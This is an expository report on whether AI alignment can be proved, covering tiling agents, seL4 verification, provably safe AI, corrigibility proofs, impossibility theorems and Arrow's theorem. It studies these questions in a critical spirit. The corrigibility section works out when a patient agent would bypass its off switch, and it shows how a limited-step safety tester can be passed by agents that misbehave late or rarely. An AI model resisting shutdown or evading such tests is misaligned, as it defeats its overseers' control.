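The interpreter that skips instructions to open the safe avoids the problem, because the proof that the safe stays shut does not rely on anything the inner program has proved. The drawback is that the system can never replace the interpreter.

Another way is to give each successor a weaker theory from a sequence. T₀ is PA, T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄. But each generation can prove less than its parent, and after five generations the agents reach T₀ and can go no further by this route. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows more generations, but still a finite number.

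An agent can also compare its successor with itself instead of proving outright that the successor is safe. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), programs choose their own successors in a game that they can lose at any step. Program X accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X doesn't lose at its first step, so if PA is sound, neither does Y. That means X can't lose within two steps, so neither can Y, and so on. X accepts itself, because PA proves that X can't lose sooner than X does, and the successors don't get weaker. The argument that X never loses still relies on the soundness of PA, which X can't prove in PA but its designers can accept. The main limitation is that the setting is so simple, with an exact definition of losing, while real harm is much harder to define.

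Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, changes what the agent has to prove. The example is a bot that counts as good if it takes a chocolate and only admits good successors. If the bot tries to prove that everything with a proof of goodness really is good, Löb's theorem blocks the proof. Payor thinks the mistake is to expect a proof of fixed length to guarantee that all future proofs, however long, are sound. Payor tentatively proposes that the agent instead prove that proofs of safety will exist when they are needed, and notes that the idea had come up 13 years earlier. The agent then lacks a proof that its successor will be safe, which is what people care about. Somebody still has to trust the theory from outside to get from "there will be a proof that the successor is safe" to "the successor will be safe".

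*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the obstacle and requires only that an AI approximately trust its successor for a limited period. That may be enough for a system that people inspect regularly, but it guarantees nothing after the period ends.

Most real decisions rest on probabilities, not proofs. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. An agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self.

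In the easiest result, an agent that plans its response to every possible situation at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it is built. The result doesn't address how an agent can trust decisions it cannot foresee, which a powerful AI would have to do because it could not plan everything in advance.

An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing it is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues therefore need further assumptions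 to prove that this kind of agent doesn't prefer to modify itself. One is that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent's estimate of how well its future choice will turn out is no lower than it would be if the agent already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present their results as sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe.

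Even a complete theorem of this kind would not show that an AI was aligned. An agent that sees no reason to modify itself will keep bad goals as reliably as good ones, so the first version still has to have good goals.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about future choices. If the agent underestimates its future choice by at most ε, it can overrate a self-modification by at most ε. For an agent that learns from experience, the error shrinks towards zero on average. The theorem still allows each modification to change only one response. It also assumes that the agent's choices in different situations are independent. That assumption is unnecessary if the agent accepts a result that may not be the best possible, or if it must keep exploring its environment.

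An average error that tends to zero is weak protection when a mistake may be permanent. An agent that makes a serious error at decisions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has an average error that tends to zero, but it never stops making these errors, and any one of them might permanently remove a safeguard. Learning may not prevent this because, as Demski and colleagues point out, an agent never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

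## Software and AI designs that come with proofs

Nobody has a working construction, meaning one superintelligent system that can be built and that people know is aligned before they run it. But programmers have proved strong properties of ordinary software, even though Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to it just as they do to AI. Several researchers want to extend this method to AI.

### The seL4 kernel

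The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Their proof links three descriptions of the kernel:

1. An abstract specification defines the effect of each request to the kernel, but not how the kernel achieves it.
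2. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code is what programmers compile and run.

Every step the C code can take matches a step in the executable specification, which matches a step in the abstract specification. A proof assistant, a program that checks each inference mechanically, confirmed the whole argument.

Klein and colleagues assume that user programs can do anything, so their theorem covers every program that anyone might run on the kernel, including malicious ones. The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes and that every request to it finishes. The proof establishes this for one program and infinitely many inputs, although no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they finish. Like the interpreter that skips every instruction to open a safe, the kernel runs programs whose behaviour nobody can predict and controls what they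 can reach.

The designers also made the kernel easy to verify by keeping it small, running it on one processor with interrupts mostly switched off, and moving device drivers and decisions about sharing memory into separate programs. They then had to prove only that the kernel's mechanism for handing out memory works, not that those programs use it sensibly.

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in the processor's instructions. The proof is 200,000 lines long and, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, covers 7,500 of the lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and libraries. The proof work on the C code uncovered 144 defects, in addition to 16 already found through ordinary use.

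Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. On some processors, automatic tools have since verified the compiled program too, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the other assumptions, and also lists the assumption that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. The proof that programs can't read each other's secrets does not cover leaks through timing.

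The failures have come from these assumptions. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, in testing or in use. In the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code.

Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might call this a proof that the code has precisely the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the code when both are in the same notation, and much easier to reason about. That is a good answer for a kernel, because its designers knew what a kernel should do and could write the abstract specification in about four person-months. It is much less clear what a specification for an AGI would contain.

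### Proof-carrying AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose extending this kind of guarantee to AGI. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and an AI would rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets a specification. People would generally deploy this code instead of a neural network. Secure hardware would check the proof and would not run anything without one. In their example, terrorists ask an AGI to design a virus. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require a proof of safety before operating.

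The hardware works much like the output filter, but it requires a proof of safety instead of a judge's approval. It can accept proofs from an untrusted AI because an invalid proof fails the check no matter who wrote it. The proposal also avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as the checker stays fixed.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to a guarantee of safe, controlled AGI, arguing that even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible. It can't, but a proof shows only that something is impossible within a formal model. One of their examples of an easy specification is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A computer could meet that specification even if an AI talked an employee into revealing a password.

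*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The paper proposes requiring developers to provide such guarantees above some threshold of risk or capability.

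In the simplest case, let W be the set of all the ways the world might respond according to the model, and let φ(π, w) mean that the AI system π has only acceptable effects if the world responds in way w. The verifier then has to prove:

for every w in W, φ(π, w).

To conclude that the AI is safe in reality, people also need to know that the actual world is in W and that φ captures what they want, neither of which the verifier can establish.

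By 2026, engineers had built parts of the infrastructure that these proposals need, but no general AI with such a guarantee. At the seL4 Summit 2025, Gerwin Klein announced that the share of Arm-based platforms with a verified version of seL4 had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. One new platform needed no work from proof engineers. At the seL4 Summit 2026, a team from the company Galois presented a verified driver for a network card, and John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described a framework in which AI agents help write and verify components for systems built on seL4. All of this is conventional software, and verifiers have proved only narrow rules for neural networks.

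### Modelling the physical world

The critic Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can write the world model. In an exchange with Omohundro, he argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove that an action is safe. He also argued that the limited use of formal methods in industry shows how difficult they are.

Omohundro accepted that formal methods are not yet widely used, but replied that better AI would make proofs much easier to produce and that the threat from AI would make them more necessary. On physics, he answered that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers also have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some scientists are translating such models into proof assistants. He also argued that people can design systems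 that are easy to verify, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones.

The point about fundamental physics is the weakest of these. Knowing the laws isn't enough to calculate their consequences. Another participant in the exchange remarked that a physicist who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure. Scientists fill such gaps with measurements and approximations. These are often excellent, but a proof has to take them as assumptions. A model of a patient would also need the patient's current state, which the laws of physics don't supply.

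Designing for verification is a much better answer, as seL4 shows. A world model has to allow for everything that can happen, but it doesn't have to predict what will. Klein and colleagues deliberately left much of the hardware's behaviour open so that the seL4 proof would depend on as few assumptions as possible, and they left users' behaviour entirely open. The same approach could work for a lock or a laboratory door.

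It works less well when an AI has to achieve something in the world. If the model of a patient allows any reaction to any drug, no prescription is provably safe. To prove one safe, the designers have to exclude some reactions, and they may exclude one that occurs. A looser model is more likely to be true but lets the AI do less, so the capability condition applies to the choice of world model as well as program.

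Even software can run into this problem. Another reader imagined a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Ruling this out would require a model of every server the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs.

When readers asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he had the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure, such as computers, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on, against attack by AI. Much of this infrastructure can be described with manageable models. But this approach limits what an AI can do instead of aligning it. One reader objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge", and that the period before all AIs ran on proven infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

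### Agents that accept correction

Another approach is to give the AI a goal simpler than the whole of human values and prove something about that goal. One such goal is corrigibility, which means letting people correct the AI or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out five conditions for a corrigible agent: it shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from shutting it down, doesn't bring about its own shutdown, creates only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task.

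Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an agent of a certain design meets these conditions in a simple game, and also that no algorithm can check every agent for them. In each round the agent can act at once and bypass the off switch, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in this table are one choice that satisfies the theorem for a single round, if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and side effects cost either nothing or a full point:

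| Score | How the agent earns or loses it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down | 7 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the off switch stays as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | 0 if it has no side effects, −1 if it has | 3 |
| Task | −1 to 1, depending on how useful the result is | 1 |

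An agent that waits leaves the switch alone and scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it does as badly as possible on everything else. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Waiting is therefore better, whatever the task and however clever the agent. Similar comparisons show that the best policy is also truthful and cautious.

The proof is correct, and it is short because the first score rewards the desired behaviour directly. It shows that the agent asks permission, but not that the result is good. Nayebi gives the example of a person who approves everything. If every approved action scores −2 and shutting down scores −1, the agent meets all the conditions for a single round and does harm every time. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that shutting down does no harm on average and that the person is vigilant, meaning they refuse any action expected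 to turn out worse than shutting down. Vigilance is a demanding assumption when the agent understands its proposals far better than the person does, although its messages are true.

### Patience and errors

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because breaking a rule now may increase the agent's later rewards. How much this matters depends on the discount factor γ, the value the agent places on a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. Suppose that acting once without approval would raise the task score by one point in every later round. With the weights in the table, the agent loses at most 30 points across the four safety scores for the violation. Over a long run, an agent with γ = 0.99 gains about 99 points from it, so it will bypass the switch.

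A larger weight on deference would prevent this. If the weight were 100, the violation would lose 200 points on that score alone. But Nayebi's proof must also cover violations that change the safety scores in later rounds, and larger weights magnify those changes too. According to the appendix, larger weights are enough for the proof only if γ is below a limit of at most 1/3, which means a reward three rounds away counts for less than 1/27 of the same reward now. An AGI that carries out long projects would need to plan much further ahead.

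For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but a cap also reduces the penalty for a violation. If each round's total reward is at most M in size, a violation lowers the reward by at most 2M in the round where it happens. Nayebi's proof must allow for a gain of up to 2Mγ/(1 − γ) in later rounds, which is at least 2M when γ is 1/2 or more, so a uniform cap can't make the proof work for such agents.

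The theorem also allows for errors in scores the agent has learned from data. The abstract describes these as average (mean-squared) errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history. Developers can estimate the average error by testing, but limiting the largest error brings back the problem of checking every input. The effect of errors also grows quickly with time. With γ = 1/4, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds contains a factor of about 350,000.

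The guarantee of benefit over many rounds almost never applies, because it holds only if the errors are zero and the task score is at its maximum in every round without a safety failure.

Nayebi's February 2026 version claims less than the first. The 2025 abstract announced the "first implementable framework" for corrigibility, while the later one claims a complete formal solution "in the off-switch game". The later paper also says that this is not a ready-made solution for current language models. An earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), constructed a safety layer for agents of any level of ability and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the layer.

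### The agent after a hack

Nayebi's undecidability result is about agents whose values an attacker may have replaced. No algorithm can tell, for every agent and environment, whether a violation will ever occur. The proof uses essentially the same construction as HaltHarm. The paper also contains a proof about one design.

For an arbitrary agent, Nayebi proposes checking only a limited number of steps. A tester simulates the agent many times for that number of steps, adds random noise to protect private data, and estimates how often a violation occurs. The running time stays reasonable as long as the number of steps does. Nayebi calls this a "decidable island".

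The test doesn't establish quite what Nayebi claims. An agent should count as safe if the probability of a violation within the limit is zero, but the procedure outputs "safe" whenever the estimate is below 1/4. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. A stricter threshold and more runs would give a useful upper bound on the failure rate, but no finite number of random runs can distinguish zero from a sufficiently small probability. The result also depends on how well the simulator matches the environment, and an agent that misbehaves only after the last simulated step will pass.

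### Cheaper proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing proof-carrying code into four steps: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones, and they wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to produce.

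In August 2026, a team of AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no gaps and uses only the three standard axioms of the proof assistant Lean. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Lean's main library. This is also 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof, though lines in different systems are only roughly comparable. The agents produced about six billion tokens in total, according to Anthropic, and used a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, helped to build.

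A mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem says Claude has done it, The Next Web reported in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. AI is also getting better at proofs about software, and a proof that once took a team of specialists years may soon be routine. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from the seL4 microkernel.

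In both cases, though, people had already written down what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anyone can see that this is the right statement, and it needs no model of the physical world. The seL4 benchmark likewise consists of theorems that engineers had formulated during the original project. But nobody has an accepted formal statement of "acts as the people it serves intend" to give to the agents, and people who disagree about values may not agree on one.

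A simple bound shows how much proofs can reduce the risk of harm. Let m be the probability that the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters, and let p be the probability that the AI does harm if both are right. The probability of harm is then at most m + p. If m is 1% and p is 5%, a perfect proof reduces p to zero and the bound from 6% to 1%. Further proofs about the same model and specification cannot lower the bound any more, because they do not change m.

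Proofs that take little work can also help reduce m. During the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, and about half of these changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design. If proofs take little work, designers can try out many draft specifications and see what follows from each. This exposes conflicting requirements, but not requirements that nobody thought to write down. Designers can also use looser world models, which need longer proofs because they allow for more possibilities.

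The same goes for facts about the world that nobody has recorded correctly. Engineers who verify a device driver need a model of the device, which they traditionally take from the manufacturer's datasheet. At the 2026 summit, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warned that datasheets are "often incorrect and/or incomplete", so a driver can be provably correct and still fail on the real device. His group instead derives the model from the chip's design files, which it has because the chip is open-source. A patient or an economy has no design files, so an AI that acts on either will need a model based on observation, and a proof can't be more reliable than that model.

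## A proof that no AI is safe, trusted and general

The theorems of Turing and Rice rule out a test that works for every program, so a builder can avoid them by choosing which program to build. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a theorem that can't be avoided this way, because it applies to each AI system separately. The paper concludes that no system can be safe, trusted and general at once. The theorem would rule out a working design if those words had their ordinary meanings.

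### The definitions

An AI system, in the paper's sense, receives one instance of a task, such as a program to check, and either solves it or abstains by outputting "don't know". It may use random numbers. The three properties are:

- **Safe:** the system never makes a false claim. On every instance it is either correct or abstains. If it uses random numbers, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
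- **Trusted:** everyone in some group of people assumes that the system is safe. They may rely on a proof, on tests or on both, and they may be wrong.
- **AGI:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

These terms come from the first version (September 2025). The peer-reviewed version by Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The main theorem is the same, but the new terms describe it better, so this report uses them from here on.

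The full theorem is that for every accurate and trusted system, there is an instance that people can provably solve but the system never solves.

### A program built from the system

The simplest case is a system A that always finishes, uses no random numbers and checks whether programs halt. The proof goes like this:

1. Write a program called Contrary, which contains a copy of A and runs it to find out whether Contrary halts. Programs can refer to their own text, so this is allowed.
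2. If A outputs "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If A outputs anything else, Contrary stops.
3. The output "halts" would therefore be false.
4. The output "doesn't halt" would also be false, because Contrary would then stop.
5. If A is accurate, it must abstain. Contrary then stops, so "halts" was the right answer after all.
6. People who trust A assume that it is accurate. They can follow steps 3 to 5 without running anything and conclude that Contrary halts. They have solved an instance that A never solves, so A is not a human-level reasoner.

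This is the diagonal argument again, except that the tester may abstain. Abstaining keeps A from being wrong but not from falling short.

A longer version of the proof covers systems that use random numbers or may never finish. In this version, Contrary takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a supposed run of A on P, and checks the record step by step. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, Contrary runs P on the same two inputs and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise it outputs 0. If A is accurate, P halts whenever Contrary runs it, so Contrary always halts. But if A had any chance of giving that verdict on Contrary, a record of such a run would exist. Given its own text and that record, Contrary would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible.

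### The person's advantage

The person in step 6 does not reason better than A. Anyone can prove that Contrary halts *if* A is accurate, and A may be able to prove this too. The person then assumes that A is accurate and concludes that Contrary halts. A can't use that assumption to output "halts", because the output would make Contrary loop.

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1961, when J. R. Lucas claimed that Gödel's theorem shows the human mind is not a machine. Lucas argued that people can see that Gödel's sentence for a consistent theory F is true, although F cannot prove it. But as *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* points out, F can prove that if F is consistent, the sentence is true. Lucas must therefore also assume that people can tell that F is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan state the corresponding assumption explicitly, calling it trust, and they don't claim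 that people can outdo every machine.

For the simple kind of system in the six steps, though, the theorem holds without assuming trust or accuracy. A person can run A on Contrary and wait for the output. If A abstains or outputs "doesn't halt", Contrary halts, and if A outputs "halts", Contrary loops. Either way, the person can now prove what Contrary does, and A has failed to solve the instance. So by the paper's definition, no system that always finishes and uses no random numbers is a human-level reasoner, as long as people can wait for its output. Such a system can't become general by giving up accuracy.

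### Planning, networks and harm

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning. A planning problem has a start, a goal, a set of moves and a program that calculates where each move leads. They turn the halting problem into a planning problem by treating each step of a program's run as a move and halting as the goal. An accurate, trusted system must then abstain on some problem even though a short proof shows that the goal cannot be reached. If the system always finishes, there is also a problem for which people can provably find a plan and the system cannot.

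Another task is to decide whether a path connects two points in a finite network. For any number T, there is a network of size T on which an accurate system must abstain if it runs for fewer than about T steps, while people who trust it have a short proof that there is no path. Here the system only lacks time, since with several billion steps it could follow the connections in a network of size one billion and find the answer.

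The result closest to AI safety concerns programs that may enter a "harmful" state. The instance given to A is a program that does harm if and only if A outputs "harmless", much like Pérez-Acle's program that opens the safe if it finds a certificate of its own safety. An accurate A therefore never outputs "harmless" for this program, although the program is harmless. The same construction works for every property that Rice's theorem covers, provided that A always finishes and that running A doesn't itself determine whether the program has the property, for instance by doing harm.

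Panigrahy and Sharan also relax accuracy to a form of calibration. If A outputs "halts" with probability p, the program's own probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "doesn't halt". They build a program that runs A on the program's own code many times and compares how often A outputs "halts" with the tosses of a fair coin. If A outputs "halts" 60% of the time, the program almost always detects this and loops, so it halts at most 1% of the time. If A outputs "halts" 30% of the time, the program halts at least 99% of the time. Both gaps exceed 0.25. Exactly 50% fails too, because the comparison then rarely ends and the program rarely halts. So a calibrated A never outputs "halts", although the program almost always does halt.

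The theorem's conclusion that A always abstains is slightly too strong, because the definition would let A output "doesn't halt" up to a quarter of the time. A larger problem is that the paper's definition of calibration isn't the usual one. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, so one unusual day makes little difference. The paper's definition has to hold for every program separately, so one strange program is enough to violate it.

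### For every system, some task

The theorem does not identify a task that every system fails, and no single instance of these tasks defeats every system. If somebody has proved the answer to an instance, a system can output that answer for that instance and "don't know" for everything else. This system is accurate, anyone who has checked the proof can trust it, and it solves the instance.

Turing (1950) made this point in reply to the objection that machines can't think because each has a question it must fail on. The question describes a machine closely related to the one being tested, and a different machine may be able to answer it. Turing called catching a machine out this way a "petty triumph" over that one machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

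Panigrahy and Sharan consider retraining A to solve its own Contrary. This produces a new system, A′, with its own Contrary. They are right that the theorem still holds however many times the system is retrained this way. But A′ may solve the old Contrary easily and fail on the new one only because the new one contains A′, so the failure is very little evidence of how capable A′ is.

Franco and Gershenson show that the same argument works against any algorithm that labels agents safe or unsafe. They add that limiting the algorithm to a small collection of agents does not remove the problem, because somebody must then decide which agents belong in the collection. This objection is fair when someone has to judge agents sent in by strangers, but not when a developer is building one agent.

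Pérez-Acle compared contrived cases with ordinary ones. He wrote an adversary against each of eight program checkers, at eight different time limits. The one checker that simulated the adversary for the full time allowed was always right, and the other seven were always wrong. By contrast, running each of his random programs for 128 steps exposed every one known to be unsafe.

A model that abstains on its own Contrary may lack no ability that anybody wants, whereas a medical AI that could not recognise heart attacks would lack an ability that doctors have, and patients would die as a result. Some other tests of predicting halting matter more. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) examines leading language models on problems from a competition for verification tools, in which the task is to predict whether a program halts for all inputs. Those programs don't contain the model that is judging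 them, and a model that did badly on them would lack a useful skill.

Panigrahy and Sharan defend their definition with an example from chess. They argue that if most players could solve certain positions that a supposedly human-level system struggled with, the system would be missing something about human thought. The argument is reasonable for chess, because a position contains no copy of the system and the same weakness could make it lose other games. It is much less convincing when the instance is built from the system and is hard only for that system.

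They also suggest, more tentatively, that programs that call the AI itself may become plausible once systems are general-purpose. For instance, an attacker who has a copy of an AI code reviewer could write a program that runs the reviewer on the program's own code and does harm if the verdict is "harmless". The reviewer should withhold its approval, as the theorem requires of an accurate system, and this would only block a program that nobody needed.

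### Whether people would pass

The paper's test for human-level reasoning requires a system to be able to solve every instance for which some human has a provable solution, so the system must match all of humanity combined. No individual comes close to passing this test, since most mathematicians can't prove most of the theorems that other mathematicians have proved.

People can also be asked questions about their own answers. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Will you answer no to this question?" Either yes or no would be false. If she never says anything false, she has to stay silent, and anyone who trusts her can correctly predict that she won't answer no. By the paper's standard, Alice is accurate and trusted, and therefore not a human-level reasoner.

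The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts a similar reply that C. H. Whiteley made to Lucas in 1962. Whiteley's example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would be inconsistent if he asserted it, so the sentence is true, but only others can consistently assert it.

The comparison isn't exact, since nobody has the text of a person's "program". The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected to Lucas that if people are machines, they may be too complicated for anyone to write down the sentence they can't prove. The limit would still exist, but it would be hard to demonstrate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that if a computer could list all his mathematical beliefs, he apparently couldn't consistently believe that they are consistent.

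The theorem doesn't apply to real people, mainly because they make mistakes and so aren't accurate in the paper's sense. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is error-prone and say they are not arguing that it is strictly superior. Contrary shows that an outsider can sometimes answer a question that its subject cannot, but given those errors, it isn't evidence of an ability that people have and machines must lack.

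### True statements and good conduct

An AI can be accurate without being aligned. If a poisoner asked which household chemicals are lethal together, an accurate system could answer correctly and completely. It could also mislead people with carefully chosen truths, or empty their bank accounts without making any claim. The definition covers only the answers a system gives to task instances, while alignment also depends on what the system does and which truths it tells.

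An aligned AI also doesn't have to be accurate. A doctor who occasionally misreads a scan is still trying to do what her patients want, and an assistant that guessed wrong about one contrived program would do less harm than that. Panigrahy and Sharan say that safety covers much more than their definitions and can be hard even to specify for complex tasks. So the theorem doesn't rule out a capable system being aligned, or people knowing that it is.

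### The price of a universal negative

The theorem holds for every system because accuracy and human-level reasoning are both required on every instance. A system is inaccurate if it makes one false claim, and less than human-level if it misses one instance. The proof therefore needs only one instance, which it can build from the system itself. If the definition of human-level reasoning made an exception for programs built this way, failing on Contrary would no longer make a system less than human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser definitions, which their result doesn't rule out, could still be useful in many applications.

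Research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods, has followed the same course. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) gives a formal definition under which every computable language model hallucinates, whatever its design, training data or prompts. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) reports that people have cited such results to argue that hallucinations "can't be stopped". The paper accepts the theorems but argues that the errors can still be made rare enough to hardly matter. It draws a comparison with computers, which are useful even though there are uncountably many functions they cannot calculate.

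A proof that no AI can be aligned in the ordinary sense would have to weaken the definitions, so that "safe" allows honest mistakes and "general" allows the occasional gaps that every person has. It would then have to show that every capable system fails seriously enough to count under those definitions, and a program that does the opposite of whatever the system predicts doesn't show that.

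## Theorems about conflicting human values

Melo and colleagues' output filter needs a judge function, and a proof like seL4's needs a specification. Some writers argue that nobody could supply either for human values, because people want incompatible things and so give an AI no consistent target. If they are right, the non-existence claim is true because human values conflict, not because of any property of computers.

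### Arrow's theorem

These writers often cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow asked how a group could combine its members' rankings of some options into one group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for the procedure:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
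- **Social ordering:** its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everybody prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions if there are more than two options.

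Majority rule shows how the conditions collide. Suppose a town asks an AI to plan its flood defences, and the options are no wall (A), a low wall (B) and a high wall (C). Three residents rank them:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bo | B | C | A |
| Cal | C | A | B |

Ann wants to save money and Bo wants cheap protection. Cal thinks a low wall is a waste because a serious flood would go over it. Ann and Cal prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Ann and Bo prefer B to C, so B beats C. But Bo and Cal prefer C to A, so C beats A. Majority rule therefore gives a cycle instead of a ranking, and whichever option the AI chooses, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative.

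If Cal decides that a low wall is better than none, his ranking becomes C, B, A. B then beats both A and C, and C beats A, so majority rule ranks the options B, C, A, although the residents still have three different favourites.

The economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why this works. Suppose the options lie along a scale, such as the height of a wall, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, majority rule then always gives a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite first. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of the options along a line fits all three rankings in the original cycle.

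Arrow's theorem therefore concerns procedures that must give a ranking "no matter what these preferences turn out to be", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Like the no-general-test claim, it rules out a single method that works in every case, but doesn't imply that any given case is hopeless. The independence condition also involves comparing different sets of preferences. For example, suppose each resident gives two points to their best option and one to the next. In the original case, all the options tie with three points each. After Cal's change of mind, C has three points and A has two. C has moved above A although nobody has changed their mind about A and C, so the points system breaks independence. Residents who have only one decision to settle may not care about this.

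This reply to Arrow has limits. Developers usually choose a procedure before they know everyone's preferences, and an AI that served all of humanity would probably meet some cycles. In 1976 economists proved versions of the theorem for a single, fixed set of preferences. These replace independence with a neutrality condition: if people divide in the same way over two pairs of options, the group must rank both pairs in the same way. But if a transfer of money would benefit Paul at Peter's expense, and each cares only about his own wealth, Paul will favour it and Peter will oppose it whether Paul is the poorer or the richer of the two. An AI that obeyed the neutrality condition therefore could not favour transfers from the rich to the poor without also favouring transfers from the poor to the rich.

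More information helps too. Arrow's procedures use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If the residents score the options out of 10 instead, the original cycle can disappear:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bo | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Cal | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 15 |

The low wall wins. However, people can change the result by exaggerating their scores. Cal prefers A to B, and if he raised his score for A from 2 to 7, A would win with 17. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists grades, approvals and judgements about propositions among the kinds of input that researchers have studied since Arrow.

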